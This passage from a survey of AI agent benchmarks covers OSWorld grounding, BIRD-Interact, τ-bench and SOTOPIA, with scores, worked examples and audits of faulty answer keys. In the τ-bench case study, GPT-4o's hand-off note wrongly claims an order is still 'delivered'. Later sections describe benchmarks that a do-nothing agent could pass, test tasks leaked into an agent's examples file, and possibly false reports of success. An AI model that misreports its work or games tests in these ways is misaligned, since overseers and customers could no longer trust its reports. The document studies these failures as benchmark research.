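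Suppose the agent notices a share c of its misses and can undo and retry those steps, with the same chance of success each time. The probability that a step eventually succeeds is then

p + p(1 − p)c + p(1 − p)²c² + … = p / (1 − (1 − p)c)

With p = 0.95 and c = 0.8, this is about 0.99, and the agent completes 20 steps 81% of the time. Noticing four out of five misses helps almost as much as raising accuracy from 95% to 99%.

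Even this version is too simple, because retries aren't independent. A model that mistakes one icon for another will probably do it again on the same screen. Some mistakes are also hard to notice, such as typing text into the wrong field, and others can't be undone, such as sending an email.

Tasks also differ in difficulty. If an agent is 100% accurate in half its tasks and 90% accurate in the other half, its average accuracy is 95%. Because its misses are concentrated in the harder half, it completes 56% of 20-step tasks without a miss, compared with 36% if it were 95% accurate in every task.

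An agent can also reduce n, the number of steps. *HybridCUA* (2026) points out that repeating operations through a GUI creates long sequences in which errors can build up, even for tasks that a short program could do, such as filling blank spreadsheet cells in OSWorld.

### How far aim still limits agents

The rise from 5% to 27% on OSWorld shows that visual grounding was a severe limit for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues argue that it was still a severe limit for GPT-5.4. They gave the model nearly 200 tasks on a Windows machine and found that action grounding was the most important source of error in office work. But *OSWorld 2.0* found that basic control of the GUI was no longer the main obstacle for models of about the same generation. These models more often got a required detail wrong.

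Looking at which actions the agents took helps reconcile the two findings. In most OSWorld 2.0 tasks, GPT-5.5 worked mainly outside the GUI, so it avoided a lot of difficult mouse work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, complex actions such as drags failed much more often than clicks. Long workflows also give an agent more time to correct a bad click, but they contain more details that it can forget.

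Zhang and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from the original OSWorld, where they had GPT-5.4 write the instruction for each step and changed only the model that chose the positions on the screen.

| Model choosing positions | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | CUActSpot (%) | OSWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 71.1 | 15.4 | 37.7 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 65.8 | 15.3 | 38.2 |
| Phi-Ground-Any-4B | 26.3 | 44.4 | 42.4 |
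| GPT-5.4 | 44.5 | 63.6 | 44.1 |

The two models with the highest ScreenSpot-Pro scores did worst on OSWorld. Skill at the rarer actions in CUActSpot seems to help, but a fourfold difference in scores on those actions goes with a gain of only about six points on OSWorld. That gain is uncertain because there are only four models and each OSWorld score has a standard error of two to three points.

Finding small buttons is therefore probably no longer the main obstacle for the leading models on ordinary desktop tasks. They still seem to struggle with precise dragging and drawing in tasks that a script can't do, such as retouching part of a photo. But these tests used GPT-5.4 and its contemporaries. GPT-6 Astra scores about twice as high as GPT-5.4 on ScreenSpot-Pro, and it may also be better at dragging.

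## BIRD-Interact: querying and changing a database for an unclear user

An agent that writes SQL has no button to miss. Its task is to match the user's words to the right tables, columns and stored values, and to whatever the organisation means by a term such as "active customer". Then it has to write a statement that does what the user meant. Suppose a shop keeps this invented table, called `orders`:

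| order_id | customer | amount | status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 120 | paid |
| 2 | Ana | 90 | paid |
| 3 | Ben | 400 | refunded |
| 4 | Cara | 250 | paid |

The owner asks for the shop's best customer, and the agent writes:

`SELECT customer FROM orders GROUP BY customer ORDER BY SUM(amount) DESC LIMIT 1;`

The query adds up the value of each customer's orders and returns Ben, who has the largest total but got all his money back. Excluding refunded orders gives Cara, and counting orders instead of money gives Ana. All three queries run without error, and nothing in the table shows which one the owner wanted.

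People who write SQL for a living make similar mistakes. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) checked the reference answers in two tests of text-to-SQL, which means turning a question into a SQL query. One question asked for the driver with the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorted lap times stored as text, which puts "11:00.365" before "2:05.000", so it could miss the slowest lap. The query still gave the right answer on the original data, and failed only after Jin and Zhu added a very slow lap. In another question, the annotator treated "grades 1 through 12" as equivalent to K-12, which includes kindergarten.

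Better documentation helps with some of this. *ISEE* (2026) describes a system that asks a user about unclear columns and rewrites their descriptions. In a simulation, the new descriptions raised SQL accuracy by 6.45 points over descriptions that a language model had improved on its own. However, the simulated user's knowledge came partly from the reference queries, so a real user might help less.

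### One question, one query

In Spider (2018) and BIRD (2023), a model gets a question and a database and must return one query. A program runs that query and the reference query and compares the results. BIRD has larger databases and adds notes on specialised terms. Spider 2.0 uses company-style databases with hundreds of columns, and LiveSQLBench adds statements that change the database. In all four, as in AgentBench's database task, the model has nobody to ask if the question is unclear.

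The table uses figures from Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIRD-INTERACT*, which introduced a benchmark where the model can ask.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Columns per database | Tokens in the reference SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 2,147 | 27 | 30 |
| BIRD | 1,534 | 54 | 50 |
| Spider 2.0 | 547 | 744 | 412 |
| BIRD-Interact (full) | 600 | 91 | 252 |

Google Cloud has reported 76.13% on BIRD for a single trained model, compared with 92.96% for people. Such scores are hard to interpret because Jin and Zhu found errors in 52.8% of the 498 questions in a smaller official version of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0 questions whose reference queries were public. They also took 100 random BIRD questions, corrected 48 of them and retested 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first.

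About 30% of the faulty BIRD questions were ambiguous, so single-query tests already contained unclear requests. But they scored the model on whether it guessed what the annotator meant.

### A request with pieces missing

BIRD-Interact makes the lack of clarity deliberate. The full version has 600 tasks on 22 databases, and a Lite version has 300 tasks on simpler ones. The agent can consult the structure of the tables, a description of each column, and a knowledge base in which each definition links to the definitions it depends on. Twelve annotators started from clear LiveSQLBench requests and removed information, leaving an average of 3.9 ambiguities per task. They fall into four groups:

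- vague wording, such as "elderly people" without an age;
- unstated details, such as the number of decimal places or how to treat missing values;
- definitions deleted from the knowledge base;
- noise that was already in the databases, such as numbers stored together with their units.

Annotators paired each ambiguity they added with the piece of reference SQL that resolves it. For "elderly people", that SQL might be `WHERE age > 80`. Their instructions required that an expert be able to solve the task with the clarifications but not without them.

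In one task, a museum employee wants to know which artefacts need "urgent care". The chain of definitions is

urgent care → AVS → IF and CPI

where AVS is the Artifact Vulnerability Score, and IF and CPI are two quantities needed to calculate it. The annotators deleted the entry for AVS and left the other two. An agent that asks what "urgent care" means learns that it should rank the artefacts by AVS. It looks up AVS, finds nothing, and has to go back to the user for the formula. An agent that doesn't go back can still combine IF and CPI in some plausible way, and the database will return a neat ranking.

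Even an agent that asks every question can end up with a strange answer. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, print a dialogue from the Lite version in which the simulated user wants the artefacts ranked by CPI alone and supplies the formula. The agent's final query adds three ratings of an artefact's importance, multiplies the sum by 10 minus a condition number (1 for excellent, 10 for critical), and divides by 30. An artefact with three ratings of 8 therefore scores 7.2 in excellent condition and zero in critical condition. The query sorts the highest scores first and passes the test, but it puts the artefacts in the worst condition at the bottom of a list of those needing urgent care. The agent followed the definition it was given, but a curator would probably say that this definition ranks the artefacts in the wrong order.

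### Follow-up requests and executable tests

An agent gets a second request only if it solves the first; otherwise the task ends. Some second requests depend on what the first one changed. For example, the user may ask for a new table of employees who earn over $100,000, then ask for only the engineers from that table.

For the 410 analytical tasks, the checking program compares the agent's results with those of the reference query. It first removes commands that round numbers or drop duplicate rows. An agent that asks how many decimal places the user wants may therefore use a question on a detail that doesn't affect its score.

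The other 190 tasks involve managing the database, such as by adding records or creating tables, and annotators wrote separate checks for them. In one version of the museum task, the agent must create a function called `rank_urgent_care()`. The check calls the function and passes only if it returns three artefacts in the right order with the right scores, starting with an ancient scroll at 7.20. These management tasks meet all three conditions for a grounded environment, while the analytical tasks mostly don't change the database.

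The BIRD-INTERACT README describes two faults in the testing software. A bug, fixed in August 2025, prevented the agent's first solution from running properly before its second was checked, which lowered scores on follow-ups that needed a changed database. Some databases may also load empty without stopping the test, which makes results abnormally low.

### Two settings and a budget

In the fixed-dialogue setting, c-Interact, the agent receives the documentation at the start. It can ask one question per ambiguity, plus extra questions up to a limit set by the user's "patience", which is 3 by default. It then submits its SQL and, if that fails, gets one chance to repair it.

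In the free-agent setting, a-Interact, the agent decides for itself when to explore the database, ask the user or submit an answer. Each action has a price, and the agent sees how much of its budget is left:

| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Look up one column or one definition | 0.5 |
| Read the table structure, all column descriptions or all definitions | 1 |
| Run a trial query | 1 |
| Ask the user a question | 2 |
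| Submit SQL for checking | 3 |

With m ambiguities and patience p, the total budget is

B = 6 + 2m + 2p

A task with four ambiguities and patience 3 has a budget of 6 + 8 + 6 = 20 units. Reading all the documentation uses 3 units, asking about all four ambiguities uses 8, and running three trial queries uses 3. That leaves 6 units, enough for one submission for each of the two requests. The agent has room for a failed submission only if it saved units earlier, so a model that works by trial and error is at a disadvantage. Huo and colleagues call this a stress test and plan a version without the limits.

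### A simulated user with three permitted responses

The language model that plays the user has access to the reference SQL so that its answers are consistent, but this creates a risk that it will give the solution away. Huo and colleagues therefore split its work into two stages. In the first, a model only sorts the agent's question into one of three types:

- AMB, for a question about an ambiguity that the annotators prepared;
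- LOC, for a reasonable question that they did not prepare, such as which column to sort by;
- UNA, for a question that the user shouldn't answer, such as a request for the correct SQL.

In the second stage, a model writes the reply. For AMB, it works from the prepared piece of SQL. For LOC, the software first breaks the reference query into a tree of its parts and finds the relevant one. For UNA, the reply is a refusal.

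The researchers tested this design on 2,100 human-labelled questions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user with an ordinary prompt, it responded properly to only 32.6% of the questions it should have refused. With the two stages, that rose to 95.4%. GPT-4o improved from 77.3% to 97.3%.

Human experts also played the user for seven models on 100 tasks. The models' success rates with these experts correlated at 0.84 with their success rates under the two-stage GPT-4o simulator, and at 0.61 with those under an ordinary GPT-4o simulator. Seven models are too few to establish that the difference between the correlations is real. The simulator can also consult a finished query, whereas real users may start with only a vague goal, as Huo and colleagues acknowledge.

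### Scores and the value of good questions

The table shows the percentage of the 600 tasks in which each model solved the first request and the percentage in which it solved both.

| Model | Fixed dialogue: first | Fixed dialogue: both | Free agent: first | Free agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.50 | 8.67 | 29.17 | 17.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.33 | 14.17 | 27.83 | 12.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.00 | 16.33 | 20.33 | 10.33 |
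| o3-mini | 24.00 | 15.83 | 19.83 | 8.50 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22.00 | 10.83 | 13.33 | 4.17 |

GPT-5 had the best results as a free agent but the lowest first-request score of the seven models in the fixed dialogue. Huo and colleagues suspected that it wrote good SQL but asked poor questions. To test this, they gave GPT-5 the clarification dialogues that Qwen3-Coder and o3-mini had conducted on the same tasks and had it write only the SQL, a method they call memory grafting. GPT-5's success rate rose substantially with either model's dialogues, which is fairly direct evidence that its own questions had lowered its score.

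The type of task also made a difference. When acting as a free agent, GPT-5 solved 58.4% of the first database-management requests but only 15.6% of the first analytical ones. Huo and colleagues think this is because database management follows more standard patterns. The two types also have different tests, so a difference in strictness may explain part of the gap.

Another experiment varied the user's patience from 0 to 7 on the Lite version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved steadily as it got more turns. The researchers propose an "interaction scaling law", which a model satisfies if, given enough turns, it reaches its own score on clear, complete requests. The project's website, BIRD-INTERACT (2025), lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the only model found to satisfy it, so the pattern does not seem general enough to be called a law.

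The models asked for clarification about once per task, although the average task had almost four ambiguities. Questions and submissions made up 91% of o3-mini's actions, and it hardly ever ran a trial query. Almost half of Qwen3-Coder's actions were trial queries. Both models did worse than GPT-5, which divided its actions about evenly between exploring the database and interacting with the user.

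Later scores are only slightly higher. In *Learning to Retrieve*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-5 agent a memory of earlier attempts and trained a small model to choose which memories to show it. The agent's success rate on both requests rose from 13.17% to 22.17%. The starting point is lower than Huo and colleagues' 17.00%, perhaps because this agent used less reasoning. The same memory raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 17.50% to 20.83%, and a version with GPT-5.4 was first on the leaderboard in August 2026. Part of the gain may come from reusing answers, since the memories include facts from earlier tasks and the benchmark has about 27 tasks per database.

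Without memory, Wang and colleagues' GPT-5 agent completed 66.0% of the Snowflake version of Spider 2.0. Unclear requests may not explain the whole gap between this score and the 13% on BIRD-Interact, which also requires two correct answers in a row and has different databases and tests.

### The other 375 tasks

Li and colleagues wanted to compare ways of asking questions, so they needed tasks that an agent could solve once it had the answers. They took only the first request from each of the 600 tasks and wrote a clarification for every annotated ambiguity in the wording or the knowledge base. They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a dialogue in which it appeared to have already asked about each ambiguity and received the answer. Even with these answers, it failed 375 tasks (62.5%) and solved 225.

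On the 225 remaining tasks, the same model had to ask its own questions, with no limit on how many. It solved 67.1%, or about 151 tasks. By these figures, it failed about 74 tasks because the requests were unclear and 375 for some other reason.

This seems to conflict with Huo and colleagues' error analysis, which attributed over 80% of 50 failed attempts to unresolved ambiguities. Both can be true, because an agent may fail to ask about "urgent care" and also be unable to write the SQL it would need after asking. Someone reading the failed attempt would notice the missing question, but the agent would still fail if it had the answer. The analyses also used different models.

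Li and colleagues attribute the 375 failures to the difficulty of writing the SQL, and many of them probably do come from long calculations over noisy data. But their filter can't distinguish these from failures with at least two other causes. They left out clarifications about details such as missing values and tied ranks, reasoning that the tests mostly ignore them. Where a test does check these details, the model still had to guess or ask. Some reference answers may also be wrong. Ten experts reviewed a sample of 300 items from BIRD-Interact and accepted 98.7% of the SQL. But the original BIRD also went through expert review, and Jin and Zhu, who did not audit BIRD-Interact, later found errors in half of the BIRD questions they checked. It would help to have people examine a sample of the 375 tasks, because the score doesn't distinguish a faulty reference answer from a hard query.

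In 35.6% of the 225 solvable tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 got the right result without asking about every annotated ambiguity, so over half of its correct answers relied on at least one assumption it hadn't checked with the user. On a similarly filtered set of 171 Lite tasks, it solved 22.8% without any interaction, even though the annotators meant every task to be unsolvable without clarification. Some of the ambiguities evidently have an obvious default reading. A sensible employee wouldn't ask about those either, but an agent that guesses will eventually misinterpret a user who meant something else.

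Making the model ask more questions raised its accuracy on the Lite tasks from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten. On average, 4.8 of the roughly ten questions were about annotated ambiguities, 2.9 were about minor details and 1.8 had no answer. Some of the improvement may be an artefact of the simulator, which answers from the reference query, so even a question about a minor detail can reveal part of the solution.

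The model also tended to leave out questions it had planned. When told to plan its questions first, it planned 4.1 per Lite task but asked 3.3. Li and colleagues' remedy, PlanPool, keeps the questions in a list outside the conversation and blocks the final answer until the agent has asked or deliberately dropped each one. On the 225 full-version tasks, this raised the share of ambiguities the agent asked about from 68.6% to 84.6%, but accuracy stayed at 67.1%. The agent relied on fewer unchecked assumptions, which a real user might value, but the test scored only the final result.

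## Tau-bench: serving a simulated customer under company rules

In BIRD-Interact, the agent may do whatever the user wants once it understands the request, but a customer service agent also has to know when to refuse. τ-bench therefore gives the agent a written company policy along with a simulated customer and database tools. Yao and colleagues put the policy in the model's instructions from the start. The agent can take at most 30 actions per conversation, each either a message to the customer or a tool call.

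Tau-bench simulates two companies, a shop and an airline. The shop has 1,000 orders, 115 test tasks and seven tools that change the database. The airline has 2,000 reservations, 50 tasks and more complicated rules. For example, a gold member flying economy gets three free checked bags while a regular member gets one, and nobody may change the flights on a basic economy ticket. The airline's tools don't enforce either rule, so an agent can break both without seeing an error.

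Yao and colleagues deleted the policy to find out how much agents relied on it. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 4.4 percentage points on the shop tasks, where common sense covers most of the rules, and by 22.4 points on the airline tasks.

GPT-4 plays the customer, with hidden instructions that set out a name, a goal, some preferences and often a manner. The developers worded these so that the policy allows only one correct outcome. They ran GPT-4 Turbo on every retail task at least 40 times and looked for ambiguities in the tasks it never or rarely solved. With one correct outcome per task, the scoring can be exact:

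r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is either 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the reference actions produce. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information, such as a price. The score does not reflect tact or other social skills, which SOTOPIA is meant to measure.

### An exchange that allowed only one call

One retail customer, Yusuf Rossi, has received an order of five items and wants to exchange two of them for a keyboard with clicky switches and a smart thermostat that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured backlighting, he will take one without a backlight. His instructions also say he wants everything dealt with in one go.

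The agent has to learn all this from the conversation. In the attempt that Yao and colleagues print, the customer first gave his order number and asked to make "a couple of exchanges". GPT-4o asked for his email address to verify his identity, but he declined and gave his name and postcode, which the policy also accepts. He then described the keyboard but not the thermostat.

GPT-4o looked up the order and the available keyboards, found that the customer's first choice was out of stock, and offered two others. The customer only then mentioned that he would accept one with no backlight. GPT-4o listed the details, got his explicit agreement as the policy requires, and called `exchange_delivered_order_items`.

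That call was the mistake, because the policy allows only one exchange per order and requires the agent to collect all the items first and remind the customer to check that the list is complete. The tool changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". When the customer brought up the thermostat, GPT-4o found a suitable one, got his agreement and called the tool again. The tool accepts only orders with the status "delivered", so it returned an error. GPT-4o passed the case to a human and insisted in a note that the order's status was "delivered", although the first call had returned the new status.

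The expected database contained one exchange of two items and a refund of $16.63. The actual database contained an exchange of one item and a refund of $3.17, so the attempt scored zero. Every argument in the first call was correct, and the customer had agreed to the exchange. He didn't know about the rule, and real customers wouldn't either. But the rule was in the agent's instructions, and the customer had mentioned "a couple of exchanges".

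GPT-4o scored highest in 2024, with 61.2% on retail tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its retail failures. In 55% it entered a wrong detail in a tool call or gave the customer wrong information, in 25% it chose the wrong kind of action, and in 19% it handled only part of the request.

### Succeeding every time

A company that handles thousands of such exchanges needs an agent that gets the same request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

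pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts, or 75%. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain no failure, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives 32%, which would be right if 75% were the agent's true success rate. But eight attempts give only a rough estimate of that rate, and raising a rough estimate to the fourth power gives too high an answer on average.

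Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same eight attempts, pass@4 is 100%, because any four of them include a success. Pass@k suits code because a programmer can test several versions and keep one that works, but a customer can't discard an attempt in which the agent wrongly cancelled their flight.

GPT-4o's pass^8 in the shop was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its 61% success rate would have given a pass^8 of about 2%. Its failures must therefore have been concentrated in some tasks, while it solved others almost every time.

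### When the customer has to press the buttons

In τ-bench only the agent can change anything, whereas in technical support the customer has the phone and can change its settings. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose simulated customers have 30 tools of their own for checking and changing the settings of a mock phone. The state now includes two databases, one for the company's records and one for the phone. The agent can switch on roaming in the records, but it has to get the customer to turn off airplane mode.

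A program builds the tasks by combining small faults. Each fault, such as airplane mode being switched on, comes with a function that causes it, one or more tool calls that fix it, and a check that the phone works again. The combinations give 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The program also checks that each task remains unsolved until every fix is in place.

GPT-4.1 completed 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. To find out how much of the telecom difficulty came from guiding a customer, Barres and colleagues removed the customer and gave the agent a written description of the problem and all the tools, including those for the phone. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points lower when it had to guide a customer than when it worked alone, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower.

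Errors by the simulated customer could account for some of that drop. Annotators reviewed 50 telecom conversations and found three in which such an error ruined the task. That is too few to explain 18 points, so most of the drop probably comes from the difficulty of acting through somebody else. Task length also mattered. When a task needed more than seven actions, agents with a customer almost never succeeded, and agents working alone lost much of their advantage.

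Some customers also had a personality. One was a 41-year-old office administrator comfortable with ordinary phone settings, and another was a 64-year-old retired librarian who got flustered by technical terms. Agents did better with the administrator, but when the simulator had no personality, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. Scores evidently depend on details of the simulator's instructions that have little to do with the agent.

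Giving the simulated customer a phone made the simulator more reliable, because the customer's answers depend on the phone's actual settings. The simulator made at least one error in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% of retail and 47% of airline conversations. BIRD-Interact limits its simulated user's replies for a similar reason.

### Bank documents, phone calls and current scores

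Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, sells customer service agents. Its 2026 release, *τ³-Bench*, has two extensions. The first, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), replaces the short policy with a bank's 698 internal documents. According to Sierra, a task draws on an average of 18.6 of them. Some of the tools an agent needs appear only in the documents. To handle a disputed payment, an agent may have to find the right procedure, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order.

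GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of the bank tasks at launch, and the best score was 40% even when agents received exactly the documents they needed. Finding the rules is therefore a smaller problem than applying them. Barres (2026) reports that the best score had reached 37.4% by May 2026, and ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026) attributes that score to GPT-5.5.

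The second extension, *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), turns the conversations into phone calls. The simulated callers have various accents, and they interrupt, pause and call from noisy places.

| Agent | Tasks completed at launch (%) |
|---|---|
| Text, with extended reasoning | About 85 |
| Text, without reasoning | About 54 |
| Voice, clean audio | 31–51 |
| Voice, realistic audio | 26–38 |

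Many calls failed at the identity check because the agent, unlike one reading typed text, could mishear a letter of a name or email address. One wrong letter kept it from finding the customer's record, and without the record it couldn't complete any later step.

Scores on the original text tasks are now much higher. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), which collects published results, listed Claude Opus 4.6 first in August with 91.9%. A score that high leaves little room to distinguish newer models. The tasks have been public since June 2024, so recent models may have seen them in training.

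### Faults in the answer key

*Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. The best agent on all 50 scored 58.8%. After the leaderboard's maintainers removed the 24 tasks, one agent scored 83.1% on the rest, according to *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. A capable agent could therefore score only about 60% on the original tasks.

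*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such error in τ²-bench. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations and know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent made all five expected tool calls, and the final database was correct. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent gave the total as $708. The grading program failed the agent because its reply didn't contain "1628", a total that wrongly included the reservations the customer had just cancelled.

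The scoring could also be too generous. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten benchmarks. The checklist mainly requires that an agent be able to complete a task only if it has the skill being tested, and that it pass the check only if it has completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks violated the first requirement and seven violated the second.

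τ-bench violated both. In 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing at all passes. It would have beaten GPT-4o at the airline, 38% to 35%. A few other tasks only require the reply to contain some text from the database. An agent that changed nothing and sent the customer the entire database would pass 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail ones.

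This finding makes low airline scores hard to interpret, because an agent can earn credit by giving up, although GPT-4o's 35% presumably includes many tasks that required real work. The telecom tasks mostly avoid this problem, since a phone that starts out broken stays broken if the agent does nothing.

Zhu and colleagues found related faults in benchmarks discussed earlier. WebArena's language-model judge accepted an empty reply to an impossible task, and its checks overstated agents' performance by up to 5.2%. OSWorld understated performance because changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks that Zhu and colleagues examined, which lowered one agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 points.

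A harness can also leak the answers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained test tasks, according to the leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page. Sierra has since corrected many of the airline, retail and telecom tasks, using an audit by Amazon and suggestions from users, including several from Anthropic.

### Do simulated customers behave like people?

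Correct answers don't help much if the simulated customer is unlike a real one. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer, keeping GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate on the 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between two different agents, a gap of nine points would look like a clear difference in ability.

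They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, in nine groups defined by country, dialect and age. Most groups had about 40 people. Each person played the customer in four retail tasks. The study used 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, which were based on how many times GPT-4o had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer.

GPT-4o completed 45.2% of tasks with American participants, close to the simulated average, which was 50% by design. The differences were much larger when tasks were grouped by GPT-4o's success rate with the simulator. It succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had never completed with the simulator, and with 39.0% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time.

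Some of this would have happened even with a perfect simulator. A task lands in the lowest group because the agent failed it five times in a row, and some of those failures were bad luck that wouldn't recur in new attempts. The comparison between groups of people doesn't have this weakness, and it shows a gap that a single simulated customer can't reveal. GPT-4o succeeded with 50.6% of white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI.

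A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer across all 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models were easier customers than people were. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people were harder, but apparently because they followed the task's instructions poorly.

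Differences between the simulated and human conversations may explain why most simulators were easier to serve. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators also tended to provide names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while people waited for the agent to ask. In a trial on 50 tasks, telling a simulator to act more like a person made some of its habits more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the researchers' 100-point index.

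However, the human results aren't a perfect standard either, because the participants were acting out somebody else's wishes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the customer alone for 62% of them, compared with 40% of failures with simulators. A participant who forgets to mention the thermostat makes the agent fail, but a real customer who wants one is less likely to forget. Part of the gap between people and simulators may therefore come from the role-play.

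Zhou, Sun and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants judged 70.6% of the attempts that failed the database check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Faulty reference answers probably explain some of the disagreement. But participants couldn't see the database, so they might have believed false reports of success. Some may also have counted correct refusals as failures.

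The main argument for simulators is that they make repeated testing practical. Measuring pass^8 on the retail tasks takes at least 920 conversations. Seshadri and colleagues expected their participants to take nine or ten minutes per task, and at that pace people would spend about 140 hours testing each agent. Barres and colleagues paid about six cents per conversation for their simulated customer, so 920 conversations would cost roughly $54. A developer can run such a test after every change to an agent, and the simulator gets the same instructions each time.

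Simulators would still rank agents correctly if they made every agent look better by the same amount. Neither study shows that they do, because each used only one agent to compare simulators with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking.

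## SOTOPIA: conversations judged as social behaviour

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and a program can check the company's database after the conversation. Many social goals, such as making up with a friend, can't be checked this way. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides an environment for such goals. Two agents play characters and talk, and a language model then reads the conversation and scores them both.

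SOTOPIA has 90 scenarios and 40 characters. GPT-4 wrote most of the material, and the researchers corrected it by hand and threw out a tenth of the scenarios. Each character has an age, an occupation, personality traits, values, a fact other people know (such as owning two cats) and a secret. Each scenario has a situation both characters know about and a private goal for each. Each scenario is used with five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks.

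The relationship between the characters determines how much of the other's profile each agent sees:

- family members, friends and romantic partners see everything except secrets;
- acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and public fact;
- strangers see nothing.

This information can change the best strategy. An agent that wants its partner to stop texting during video calls might appeal to good manners if the partner values conformity, or to its own hurt feelings if the partner is caring.

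The agents take turns to speak, make a gesture, act physically, do nothing or leave, and they describe the first three in their own words. The conversation ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns, which was enough for people to finish most tasks. Under a version of the prompt in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), agents may leave because they have achieved their goal, feel uncomfortable or have lost patience.

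### Selling an antique chair

In one scenario, somebody is selling an antique chair on their patio for $100 and another person is interested. Only the buyer's agent knows that the buyer wants to pay $80, and only the seller's agent knows that the seller wants $90.

No price meets both goals. Suppose the buyer offers $65, the seller asks for $95, and they settle on $85, which misses each side's target by $5. An agent that can tell how far the other will move may do better, so it matters who reveals a figure first. In a similar sale of a phone, GPT-4 as the buyer sometimes opened with its target price of $454, and any further bargaining pushed the price above that. A person playing the buyer opened at $400.

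During the sale, the software stores the task and a list of what the agents have said and done. An action only adds a line to this list. If the buyer's agent writes that it hands over $85, no program checks whether the buyer has $85.

After the conversation, GPT-4 reads the transcript and gives each agent a whole-number score, with reasons, on seven dimensions. For goal completion, its instructions define 0 as minimal achievement and 10 as complete achievement. They don't specify how many points a price of $85 should get, so GPT-4 chooses the score.

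### GPT-4's scores against human ratings

To test GPT-4 as a judge, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues asked trained crowd workers to rate about 200 conversations on the same scales. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human score, first for characters played by models and then for characters played by people. The last column gives kappa, a measure of agreement between the human raters, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

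| Dimension | Range | What it covers | Models | People | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | Progress towards the private goal | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Gains and losses, now or later | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Effect on the relationship and on reputation | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Acting naturally and in character | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
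| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Learning something new and important | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaking norms or laws | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Giving away a secret | 0.22 | – | 0.95 |

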